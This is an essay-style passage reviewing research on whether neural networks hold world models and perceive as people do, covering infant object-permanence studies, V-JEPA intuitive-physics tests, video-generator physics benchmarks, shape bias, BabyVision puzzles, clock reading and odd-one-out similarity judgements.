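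Liu and colleagues probed the networks but did not intervene on them, so they showed that the networks contained these quantities but not that the networks used them. They also chose a window of two positions because they already knew Newton's laws. Their result therefore supports the argument that a learner needs the right inductive bias, though this bias is simple and contains no information about gravity itself.

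They describe the network that uses force as a physicist and the one that uses ellipses as a mere curve-fitter. This seems to understate what the second network has learned. Planets do follow ellipses, as Johannes Kepler discovered decades before Newton explained why, so a network that represents a planet's ellipse has learned something true about the world. It lacks a basis for predicting what would happen if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, which is one of Pearl's questions about intervention. People often manage without such knowledge too. A fielder can run to keep the ball's rise steady without knowing about gravity.

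### Whether networks converge on one picture of reality

If networks represent the world and not just quirks of their training data, we might expect different networks to represent it in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that they do. It reports that as vision and language models get larger, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar. It suggests that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

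To measure this, the researchers used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each picture, the researchers found its ten nearest neighbours, the pictures with the most similar lists, and then did the same for its caption. The score is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common. If two of the ten pictures nearest to a photograph of a lighthouse have captions that are also among the ten nearest to its caption, the photograph scores 0.2. Chance alone would give an average score of about 0.01.

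*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that 1,024 pictures are too few for the test. If the collection contains only three cars, both models will pick the other two as neighbours of the first because nothing else is as similar. With millions of pictures, the vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so higher scores were still possible. Longer captions helped, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

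Another difficulty is that large networks can look alike by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimated this chance similarity by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then corrected the scores for it. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured by the overall arrangement of all the items. It stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by whether items had the same nearest neighbours in both models. They concluded that networks converge on which things are near one another, but not on how far apart they are.

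Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, too large a share to count as local. When they kept the neighbourhood at 1% as the collection grew, agreement held steady. So vision and language models do agree, at a coarse level, on which items are similar. This may be because people wrote captions about the things they photographed, and both kinds of model learned from the results.

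*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that similar internal structures are not enough to show that networks represent reality. Two classifiers trained on the same watermarked pictures of horses might agree perfectly because both detect the watermark. Convergence is therefore weaker evidence of representation than the results of intervening on a single network. It also bears less on perception than the name of the hypothesis suggests, because much of people's tacit perceptual knowledge concerns fine differences, such as those between faces, and vision and language models agree least on these.

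### People's maps and people's physics

Critics often measure networks against a perfect map or a correct law of physics, but people would fail some of the same tests. In 1978 the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people in San Diego tended to place Reno to the north-east, presumably because Nevada is east of California. Reno is actually slightly to the north-west. A few years later, Ian Moar and Gordon Bower found that residents of Cambridge, England, judged the angles between familiar streets to be closer to right angles than they were. Judged this way, the angles of a triangle formed by three streets add up to more than 180 degrees, which is impossible on a flat map.

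People also make mistakes about motion. A ball that rolls out of a curved tube lying flat on a table will travel in a straight line, but McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) reported in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces* that many adults think it will keep curving. More experience does not steadily correct the mistake. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) asked college students and children aged 4 to 12 to draw the ball's path. Preschool and kindergarten children did as well as the students, and older schoolchildren did worse than both.

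*The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* repeated the earlier finding, but also found that people were more accurate when they tried to catch a real ball as it came out of the tube. Someone who draws a curve and then reaches for the right place has tacit knowledge of how the ball moves, even though it conflicts with what they believe. If Vafa and colleagues tested this person as they tested their network, they would infer one law of motion from the drawing and another from the catching. So inconsistency between tasks does not by itself show that a network lacks tacit knowledge.

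The comparison does not excuse every failure. People with distorted maps can usually get round a closed road, partly because they can look at street signs and landmarks, which the taxi networks did not have. The wandering network still managed most detours. The shortest-route network went wrong after a few unexpected turns, like a visitor who has memorised the way from the hotel to the office and gets lost as soon as a street is closed. Hardly anyone would say that such a visitor knows the city, however well they know some routes.

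## Do models learn from video how objects behave?

Psychologists have found signs that even babies, who have had hardly any practice with moving objects, have some grasp of *intuitive physics*, the everyday expectation that objects persist, stay solid, fall and move along continuous paths. Babies cannot answer questions, so the evidence comes from what seems to surprise them. Researchers now give much the same test to neural networks that have learned only from video.

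### A drawbridge and a hidden box

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies younger than about nine months don't try to lift a cloth off a toy, even if they have just watched someone cover the toy. He concluded that, for them, an object stops existing when it goes out of sight. But getting the toy takes two coordinated actions, which babies might be unable to perform even if they know the toy is there.

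Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, devised a test that requires no reaching. Babies watched a screen swing back and forth through half a turn, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it touched the box. In the impossible event, the screen kept going until it lay flat, as if the box were no longer there. The babies looked longer at the impossible event. Psychologists call this method *violation of expectation*. Researchers show matched possible and impossible events and measure whether the impossible one causes more surprise.

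*Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) repeated the test with 24 younger babies, aged about four and a half months. An experimenter lowered the box out of the way while the screen hid it. Half the babies saw the same movements with no box. The table gives the average looking time per trial.

| | Screen turns all the way | Screen stops early |
|---|---|---|
| Box behind the screen | 29.2 seconds (impossible) | 17.7 seconds (possible) |
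| No box | 15.1 seconds | 16.2 seconds |

The babies who saw no box looked about equally at both movements, so a preference for bigger movements does not explain the result. The 20 babies aged between three and a half and four months who saw the box showed no overall difference in looking time. However, the nine who had lost interest in the screen quickly did look longer at the impossible event, and Baillargeon found the same pattern in a new group, with a Mr Potato Head toy in place of the box. She left open whether the knowledge is inborn, since babies might instead be born with a way of learning it from a few observations.

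### What a long look means

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, offered an explanation that does not require babies to know anything about boxes. Babies sometimes prefer to look at something new, but they may prefer to keep looking at something they have not finished taking in. In the drawbridge test, the impossible event contains the movement that babies have already seen many times, so babies who are still taking in that movement would look longer at the impossible event.

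To separate the two explanations, Bogartz and colleagues had 36 babies get used to one of three events: the screen turning all the way with no box, stopping at a box, or apparently passing through a box. Each baby then saw all three, plus one in which the screen stopped early with no box. The researchers treated looking time as a sum:

looking time = usual level ± effect of a change in movement ± effect of a change in the box ± effect of impossibility

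Changes in the movement and the box explained much of the variation in looking time, while whether the event was impossible explained almost none (p = 0.92). Babies who had got used to the full turn with no box, as in the original study, looked at the possible event for 18.7 seconds and the impossible one for 13.9. This reverses the original finding, although the difference could be due to chance. In another experiment, babies who had seen a movement three times were more likely to prefer that movement than babies who had seen it seven times, as the explanation predicts.

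The babies in Baillargeon's study who saw no box are hard to explain this way. They had also got used to the full turn, so if babies in the study generally preferred the familiar movement, this group should have too. Bogartz and colleagues could reply that some babies take longer than others to lose interest, and that the group with the box happened to include more of them. With 12 babies in each group, this is hard to rule out.

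Psychologists still disagree about the violation-of-expectation method. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) defend it in *The violation-of-expectation paradigm*, as do Stahl and Kibbe (2022), who call it an important tool that researchers have used in thousands of studies. Paulus (2022) thinks that it depends on too many questionable assumptions and that infant psychologists should stop using it.

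Other measures of surprise have given mixed results. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, found that six-month-olds looked longer both when someone had secretly swapped an object and when they were shown a new one. Looking time did not distinguish surprise from novelty, but the babies looked at other people more after the secret swap. Pupils also widen with surprise, but Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, measured the pupils of 21 babies aged nine to ten months and found no clear effect across four kinds of violation. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* puts the ability to represent hidden objects later than Baillargeon did. So the dispute is mainly about how early children have this knowledge,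 since nobody doubts that they have it eventually.

### Surprise in a network

Researchers can measure a network's "surprise" directly as its prediction error. They have done this most often with V-JEPA, a video network from Meta. Because it is built on LeCun's JEPA design, it predicts lists of numbers that represent the hidden parts of a video, not the pixels.

To test V-JEPA, researchers give it the first few frames of a video and have it predict the lists for the frames that follow. The error is the average difference between the numbers it predicts and those it produces when it sees the real frames. For a matched pair of videos,

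surprise score = error on the impossible video − error on the possible video

A positive score counts as a right answer, so guessing would be right half the time.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, reported that V-JEPA was right on 98% of pairs from IntPhys, a test made up of simple computer-generated scenes. It did at least as well as people on a separate set of IntPhys videos. It scored 66% on a second test, GRASP, and 62% on a third, InfLevel. A network that predicted pixels and two multimodal models of the time did little better than networks with random weights. These results are weak evidence about current multimodal models, which are far more capable.

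Garrido and colleagues also trained five smaller versions of V-JEPA and compared their average scores with those of 20 untrained networks.

| Property | Test | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects persist when hidden | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 84% | 52% |
| Objects persist when hidden | InfLevel | 72% | 53% |
| Objects need support | GRASP | 98% | 58% |
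| Objects fall | GRASP | 75% | 55% |

Training did not significantly improve performance on solidity in either GRASP or InfLevel, or on collisions in GRASP. The drawbridge test depends on solidity as well as persistence, so V-JEPA seems to have acquired only part of the knowledge that Baillargeon credited to babies. The untrained networks scored 58% on support, which suggests that those videos contain some cue to the answer that a network can use without training. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the number of opening frames that gave each model its best result on each property.

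Garrido and colleagues concluded that a network can acquire intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video scored over 70% on every IntPhys property, though it saw the clips repeatedly, for the equivalent of 30 years of viewing. This is good evidence that a network can learn to expect objects to persist in simple scenes without a built-in concept of an object. It is weaker evidence against Spelke's theory, which is about what babies are born with. Spelke also proposes that babies expect objects to affect one another only by touching, and V-JEPA did worst on events involving contact.

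### A harder test

A model can partly solve many video tests by using surface patterns, according to *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026). Bordes and colleagues designed IntPhys 2 to make this harder. It tests whether a model expects objects to persist, keep their properties, move continuously and stay solid. Its more realistic scenes include shadows, changing light and sometimes a moving camera.

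In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested four networks on it. They trained one themselves on SAYCam, a set of videos from head-mounted cameras that three young children wore for about two hours a week.

| Network | Training video | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.7 million hours, mostly not from children | 52% |
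| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | Children's head cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |

People scored 96% in the study by Bordes and colleagues. The network trained on tutorials came from Garrido and colleagues, who had reported good results on the older test with 128 hours of video. The network's knowledge of objects evidently did not carry over to more complicated scenes, or at least its surprise scores no longer reflected that knowledge.

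Su and colleagues suggest that a learner may need to act as well as watch video. Their experiment is a weak test of this idea because the longest of the three children's recordings lasts 194 hours, about 1% of the 16,000 hours that a child is awake by the age of four. But the much larger video collection used to train V-JEPA 2 didn't help much either, so more video of the same sort would probably not be enough for these networks.

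The measure may also be part of the problem. In the pairs that Su and colleagues examined closely, a network's error rose and fell in almost the same way for both videos, so a little noise could determine which video had the higher average error. Scenes with fewer distractions are still easier for networks. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a newer network of the JEPA family had higher prediction error when objects jumped to another place in three simple simulated settings.

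### Whether the surprise is in the right place

If a ball disappears, the network's prediction error should rise where the ball ought to be. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) checked this by marking the patches of each video where the violation becomes visible, then calculating one surprise score from those patches alone and another from everything the network predicted.

In one pair, the score was 0.0691 in the marked patches and −0.0169 overall. The network was more surprised by the impossible event where it happened, but the usual test would have marked it wrong. This can happen because the marked area is small. Suppose it contains 5% of the patches. An average score of −0.0214 in the other 95% is then enough to reverse the result:

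0.05 × 0.0691 + 0.95 × (−0.0214) = −0.0169

In another pair, the overall score was just above zero (0.0007), but the score in the marked patches was −0.0318. The usual test would have counted this as correct, although the impossible event was easier for the network to predict in those patches.

Altogether, the two scores disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%) from a dataset called Physical Concepts. The network was a V-JEPA at an early stage of training on another collection of children's head-camera videos. By the end of training, the scores agreed on about 89% of pairs, but they had agreed about as often before training began. The network's accuracy was still close to 50% at the end, so when the two scores agreed, both were often wrong.

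The local score is more informative when a network seems to succeed. On pairs that tested whether objects move continuously, the network trained on SAYCam was right about 80% of the time by the usual score but only 54% by the local one. Most of its apparent success therefore came from parts of the picture where nothing impossible was happening. A much larger V-JEPA, trained on about two million ordinary videos, was right about 68% of the time by the usual score and 73% by the local one, so at least some of its success seems to come from the violation itself.

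Measuring error only where the violation occurs can still give misleading results. In one IntPhys pair, three networks made larger errors there on the *possible* event. Xu and Cai suspect that this was because an object moved through that area only in the possible video. A moving object is harder to predict than an empty floor. The drawbridge experiments have a similar problem, since their possible and impossible events also differed in movement.

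### Physics exams for video generators

Video generators produce a video from a picture and a written description. A test called Physics-IQ compares these videos with film of real experiments involving fluids, light, magnets and solid objects, among other things. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) applied this test to six generators, including OpenAI's Sora. It found that their understanding of physics was severely limited, and that generators whose videos looked more realistic did no better.

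Comparing videos is difficult. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the test and refined 57.6% of its samples. The rankings of six generators on the old and new versions had a correlation of only 0.46. If there were no ties, about 73% of pairs of generators stayed in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Small differences in score on the original test are therefore weak evidence that one generator is better than another.

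Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, measured the generated videos instead of comparing them with real film. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed *v* rises to a height of *v*²/4*g* and lands *v*²/*g* away, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The height should therefore be a quarter of the distance, whatever the speed and however many pixels represent a metre. In another task, two pendulums of equal length but different weight should take the same time to complete a swing.

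The exam has 40 such tasks, and each of eight generators made four videos for each task. For most measurements, marks fall gradually as the error grows. In a task that compares pendulums of different lengths, a 20% error in the predicted relationship earns half marks. An AI model also checks whether the objects persist and the video is coherent. This check counts for 15% of the total, and a video that scores below 80 on it gets no marks for physics.

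The best generator tested, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100, and the worst scored 18.81. The exam included no generators from Google or OpenAI, so it does not show how well the best current systems can do. The measurements seem sound, since computer animations that obeyed the relevant laws scored 97.5 on physics.

The generators did much better on some tasks than others. All eight scored at least 93 on the task where water had to settle at the same level in connected vessels. Every video in the free-fall task passed the coherence check, but the average score was only 27, because the distance a ball falls has to grow with the square of the time.

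Seedance also scored 96 on a task in which floating ice melts, leaving the water level unchanged. When the ice contained a stone, neither Seedance nor any other generator scored any marks for physics. The water level should fall in that case, because the stone displaces less water after it sinks than it did while the ice held it up. A generator that had only learned to keep water levels steady would do well on the first task and fail the second, but these scores alone do not prove that Seedance did this.

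Many people would also do badly on this exam. Adults often draw a ball curving after it leaves a curved tube, and few could draw a falling ball at exactly the right height in each frame. A low score is therefore compatible with knowing that things fall. The coherence failures matter more for intuitive physics, because they involve objects disappearing or turning into something else, which even young children come to regard as impossible. Only 57% of the videos for the hardest tasks passed the coherence check, compared with 89% for the easiest.

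### Missing knowledge or a faulty picture

When a generated video shows unrealistic motion, the cause can't be identified from the video alone. The generator may not have learned how such objects move, or it may have learned this but misjudged the starting situation or failed to turn its prediction into a picture. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish some of these possibilities.

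None of six video generators could produce a normally swinging lamp in any of 60 test cases. The generators were then trained further on 5,206 simulated videos of lamps hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. This training only made their output more like the videos and did not check it against an equation of motion. Afterwards, the lamps in all six generators' output responded most strongly when the ceiling shook at the lamps' natural frequency, as real lamps do.

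A more demanding test used the fact that wide swings take slightly longer than narrow ones. For a lamp released at an angle θ, in radians, the time for one swing is roughly

*T*(θ) ≈ *T*₀ × (1 + θ²/16)

where *T*₀ is the time for a very small swing. A lamp released at 60 degrees should take about 7% longer per swing than one released at 10 degrees. This effect had almost no influence on the training videos, so a generator could have matched them well without learning it. But five of the six generators reproduced it after seeing two seconds of a swinging lamp. They weren't simply copying the timing, because most of the effect remained when the researchers replaced those two seconds with a false swing whose timing did not depend on its width.

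The same generators did much worse when given only a still picture. Hunyuan left a lamp hanging motionless at 60 degrees, but it made the lamp swing correctly when given two seconds of motion, so the first failure doesn't show that it had learned nothing about pendulums. Only Wan reproduced the longer swings from a still picture, in three out of four attempts. A picture shows where a lamp is but not how fast it is moving, and most of the generators apparently could not infer that it was about to fall from rest.

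This is strong evidence that a generator can make a bad video even when it has the relevant knowledge. These generators had thousands of extra examples, though, so the result does not show that generators learn the physics of pendulums from ordinary video. Their earlier training did help. Two networks trained only on the lamp videos matched those videos more closely than Wan did, but when a picture contained three objects, both networks merged them into one, while all six generators kept them separate.

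Contact was again a weak point. When Li, Wang and colleagues trained Wan on videos of a block rocking on the floor, the block in its generated videos lost less than a third of the speed it should have lost on each impact. V-JEPA also had trouble with collisions, which Garrido and colleagues suggested may be too rare in its training videos. In both cases, the contact is also very brief.

Another approach is to tell a generator what will happen. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine video generators on 50 simulated chain reactions, such as one object knocking into another and setting it moving. Some prompts described only the starting scene, others added the event that starts the chain, and the fullest described the whole chain. The full description helped the generators include the right events but did much less to make the movement right, which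 suggests that failing to predict what would happen was not their only problem.

When only the starting scene was described, the area where things moved overlapped with the correct area by 0.19 on average, where 1 is perfect. The overlap fell to 0.04 when the movement also had to happen at the right moment. The timed measure is harsh, since a correct collision half a second late would score badly. The remaining errors may reflect gaps in knowledge of physics rather than faults in drawing, since someone can know that a domino will fall without knowing how fast.

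It may be fairer to test what generators recognise as well as what they can draw. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), whose subtitle describes models that "know more than they show", tests generators on possible and impossible videos from IntPhys and InfLevel. People who draw badly can still tell that a ball should not vanish. Similarly, a generator that leaves a lamp hanging in mid-air fails the performance standard but might still meet the structure standard, if some part of it tracks how lamps swing. The distinction matters less to an engineer using generated videos to plan a robot's movements, because the robot would rely on the video, including its mistakes.

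## Do models see what people see?

Naming the main object in a still photograph doesn't require predicting what happens next, and since about 2015 networks have been able to do it roughly as accurately as people. But they may use different clues than people do, as the horse classifier did when it relied on a watermark, so researchers also have to check which clues a network uses and which mistakes it makes.

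### Cats with elephant skin

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used software to make pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. People and neural networks then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape is called the *shape bias*. It was 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on the ImageNet collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

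ResNet-50 had learned to rely on texture, which usually works because fur and skin identify most animals in ordinary photographs. The researchers then used software to repaint the training photographs in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer indicated what the object was. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs had a shape bias of 81% and was also more accurate on images with many kinds of distortion. The same design can evidently learn to rely on either texture or shape, depending on its training data.

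Larger models came closer to people even without this treatment. In 2023 Google's ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, had a shape bias of 87%. Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted to classify pictures, reached 99%. Whether a multimodal model relies more on shape or texture can depend on the question. In 2024 Paul Gavrikov and colleagues moved shape bias between 49% and 72% by changing only the wording. People are flexible in this way too, since anyone asked what the cat is covered with would answer "elephant skin".

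Shape bias measures only whether shape or texture decides the answer when the two conflict, which hardly ever happens in real photographs. In 2025 Tom Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of clue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They found that standard networks rely mostly on local shape (small pieces of outline), not texture. If so, these networks may differ from people mainly in how little they use the overall arrangement of those pieces.

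### Equal scores and different mistakes

Two viewers who rely on different clues should go wrong on different pictures. Suppose a person and a network each misidentify 10 of the same 100 photographs. If their mistakes are unrelated, we would expect them to share one mistake, and to be both right or both wrong on 82 photographs. If they share six, they agree on 92. *Error consistency* is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieve:

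(0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2020 that the consistency between the errors of standard networks and those of people was only a little above zero, although the networks made much the same mistakes as one another. A year later they tested newer models, some trained on up to a thousand times as much data. The best were more accurate than people on most sets of distorted pictures. Their mistakes had also become more like people's, but people still agreed with one another much more than with any model.

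### Puzzles for small children

Multimodal models can answer questions about a picture, so researchers can test them on more than naming objects. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 puzzles of 22 kinds, meant to need as little language as possible. They started from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, and discarded pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge. Sixteen adults with university degrees did all the puzzles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

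| | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All puzzles | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |
| Following lines through crossings | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 0 |
| Mazes | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 8.3 |
| Counting stacked blocks, some hidden | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 9.1 |
| Finding identical figures | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Patterns made by rotation | 100 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 36.7 |

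The researchers also gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children aged 3, 6, 10 or 12. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better, but scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. That gap is only about four puzzles, and all the children came from one school, so the comparison with adults is more reliable.

Chen and colleagues blame what they call a *verbalization bottleneck*. They argue that models translate a picture into language before reasoning about it, and so lose whatever words cannot capture, such as the exact curve of an edge. In one puzzle, three tangled lines lead from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini described the route of each line in words, switched lines at a crossing and swapped two bins in its answer.

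This explanation fits the better scores on rotated patterns, which follow a rule a model can write down. But a multimodal model receives a picture as lists of numbers rather than as a description, and the numbers may have lost the detail before any reasoning starts. In *KidVis*, a similar test with 500 questions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspect that trouble with lines begins when the network cuts a picture into square patches. GPT-5 scored 82 out of 100 on questions involving visual memory but 48 on those involving tracking. Three children aged six or seven averaged about 96 on both.

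Chen and colleagues had three image generators mark their solutions on 280 of the pictures, which helps test whether having to answer in words is the main obstacle. The best generator was right 18.3% of the time, and none solved any of the mazes. These results don't suggest that drawing solves the problem, though the scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones because different models had answered in words.

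Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,400 similar puzzles, which raised its score slightly, from 13.1% to 17.9%. Its score for completing flat patterns nearly doubled, from 23.3% to 45%, but its score for tracking fell from 10.8% to 9.6%.

### How quickly the scores rose

Chen and colleagues thought that progress might require new designs that keep visual information available throughout the reasoning. But scores rose steeply within months without any obvious change of this kind. Alibaba (2026) launched its largest Qwen3.8 model in August, and its AI team, Qwen, has published results for a much smaller one, Qwen3.8-27B. The smaller model still passes pictures through a vision network into a language model. The table compares it with an earlier model of the same size.

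| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| *BabyVision* | 28.9% | 65.7% |
| Perception of real-world scenes (RealWorldQA) | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Questions about acting in physical settings (ERQA) | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| Scientific charts (CharXiv) | 78.4% | 83.7% |

The 37-point gain most likely came from Qwen training the newer model on many puzzles of this sort. The puzzle questions are also public, so some may have been in the training data. Both models have 27 billion weights, so size does not explain the gain. A general improvement in vision does not explain it well either, because the other scores rose by only two to five points. The RealWorldQA score may have had little room to rise, but the ERQA score had plenty.

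A model can do badly on such puzzles without being weak in general. Qwen reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 12.6% on *BabyVision* but 40.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 30.8% on that exam.

Training on puzzles is a legitimate way to improve at them, just as children get better at mazes by doing mazes. But the gain would mean more if it carried over to new kinds of puzzles. Chen and colleagues found that a small amount of practice transferred poorly even to puzzles of the same kinds, so Qwen's developers must have used much more practice or a better method. Still, the rise shows that a low score in January was poor evidence of a permanent limit.

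Tools account for another part of the progress. Qwen3.8-27B scored 85.6% in a setting that Qwen labels "With CI", which presumably means that the model could write and run programs with a code interpreter. A model can use a program to solve a maze without following the path by eye. The program marks the entrance, then repeatedly marks every open pixel next to a marked one until it reaches the exit. It then goes back along the marks to find the route. The model still has to recognise the walls and the entrance, but it can state the rest as a rule. In Autor's terms, the model has avoided Polanyi's paradox by replacing a tacit skill with an explicit procedure.

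People also use aids, such as a finger on the page, and developers increasingly treat tools as part of how a model sees. Meta's *Muse Spark* describes a model whose visual reasoning "runs through a real execution environment". But using tools more often does not always help. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on scientific images and gives them tools for running code and examining the picture. It asks each of its 161 questions three times. Gemini 4 Carbon came first, answering 103 questions (64%) correctly on every attempt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, although Sonnet used its tools 3.6 times as often.

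Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* gives better evidence of a broad improvement, with a task that looks nothing like a children's puzzle. For each of 50 apartments, an AI agent looks at about 20 photographs of the interior and draws a floor plan. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and people both scored 0.586. The newest models from three companies fill the top places. The tie does not show that the model and people made the same mistakes.

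### Telling the time

Clock reading is unusual among perceptual skills because nearly everyone can state the rule. The hour hand moves 30 degrees an hour and the minute hand 6 degrees a minute. Models can also reproduce this rule, but they still misread clocks. When Alek Safar released the ClockBench test in September 2025, people read about 89% of the clocks correctly, and the best of 11 models read 13.3%. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, gives 50.6% for GPT-5.4 and about 90% for people. That model is several versions old, so today's best models probably do better.

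The difficulty seems to be in measuring the hands. At 7:40 the hour hand is at 230 degrees and the minute hand is at 240, so they nearly overlap. A reader who mixes them up gets an hour hand pointing exactly at 8 and a minute hand at about 38 minutes. A clock cannot show this, because the hour hand should be more than halfway to the next number at 38 minutes past. A person who notices the mismatch can look again, which is the kind of self-correction Ryle expected of know-how. Wang and colleagues found that models instead gave rough descriptions, such as a hand "pointing near 7".

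A program can draw millions of clocks and label each one with the right time, so developers could easily train a model on them. A high score on a clock-reading test would then show that the model can read clocks, but it would be weak evidence that the model can judge other angles, such as the one between the hands of a person giving directions. Stanford HAI reports that models now master within months tests that researchers had expected to stay hard for years, and that concern about developers gaming tests is growing. To find out whether a model sees better in general, researchers need tests that its developers have not prepared it for.

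### Five-legged dogs

Some mistakes come from relying on how things usually look instead of what a picture shows. In 2025 An Vo and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things, giving a dog a fifth leg, a bird a third leg and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They asked five leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count these features. The models did well on the ordinary versions, but their accuracy averaged about 17% on the altered pictures and about 2% on the altered animals. Most of their wrong answers gave the usual number. Telling them to check their answers or rely only on the image raised accuracy by about two percentage points, while removing the background raised it by about 21. Wang and colleagues saw the same mistake with a five-legged cat, and concluded that concepts override perception in these models.

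Human vision also relies on background understanding, so the model could be using the same process with weaker evidence. Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dog in a picture is 10,000 times as likely to have four legs as five. If the visual evidence reaching the model favours five legs by 100 to 1, four is still 100 times as likely. If a person's closer look favours five by a million to one, five is 100 times as likely. The person and the model would reach opposite answers by the same rule. Weaker evidence would also explain why telling models to look carefully hardly helped, since the instruction does not give them a sharper picture.

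But people and models seem to use different kinds of knowledge to interpret pictures. The hollow mask suggests that most facts a viewer could state don't affect what they see, so a five-legged dog looks five-legged even to someone who has never heard of one. One such fact, that dogs have four legs, was enough to mislead the models.

The models' answers about famous illusions support the same conclusion. Vo and colleagues also altered pictures of illusions so that, for example, lines that are equal in the original were unequal. The models still tended to give the textbook answer for the original. The psychologist Tomer Ullman (not the Ullman who criticised Gibson) had similarly reported in 2024 that models treated plainly unequal circles as an illusion in which equal circles look unequal. People make the opposite mistake with the Müller-Lyer illusion, where they see equal lines as unequal.

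These errors resemble the mistake about Moses and the ark more than the hollow-mask illusion. People make the Moses mistake even though they heard the name correctly, and a model may likewise have registered the fifth leg and then answered a question about dogs in general. A probe could test this by trying to distinguish five-legged dogs from four-legged ones in the network's activations. If it succeeds, the information reached the model but did not affect its answer. If it fails, the network lost that information earlier, and the Bayesian explanation is more plausible. Newer models may do much better at counting legs, as they do on *BabyVision*, but a correct count alone would not show which of the two problems their developers had fixed.

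### The odd one out

Researchers can also compare people and networks on questions that, unlike counting legs, have no right answer, such as which things are alike. In the *odd-one-out* task, a person sees three pictures, say of a dog, a bear and a brown leather armchair, and picks the one that least belongs. Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million of these choices, covering 1,854 kinds of object.

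To get a choice from a network, researchers take its list of numbers for each picture and calculate how similar each pair of lists is. The odd one out is the picture left over from the most similar pair. They can also turn the similarities into probabilities. If the dog and the bear have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 1 to the armchair, the probability that the armchair is the odd one out is

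e³ ÷ (e³ + e¹ + e¹) = 0.79

A network that gives more weight to brown surfaces might pair the bear with the armchair. Guessing matches people's choices a third of the time. Because people often disagree, even the best possible prediction would match about two-thirds of their choices.

Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2023 that making networks larger barely brought their choices closer to people's. The data and the training task mattered much more. Reweighting and recombining the numbers a network uses to represent an image also helped considerably, even on sets of human judgements that the researchers had not used to find the weights. So the networks already contained much of the information people rely on, but gave it the wrong weight. Consistent with this, Florian Mahner and colleagues found in 2025 that people's choices depended mostly on what things are, whereas those of the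 network they studied depended more on how things look.

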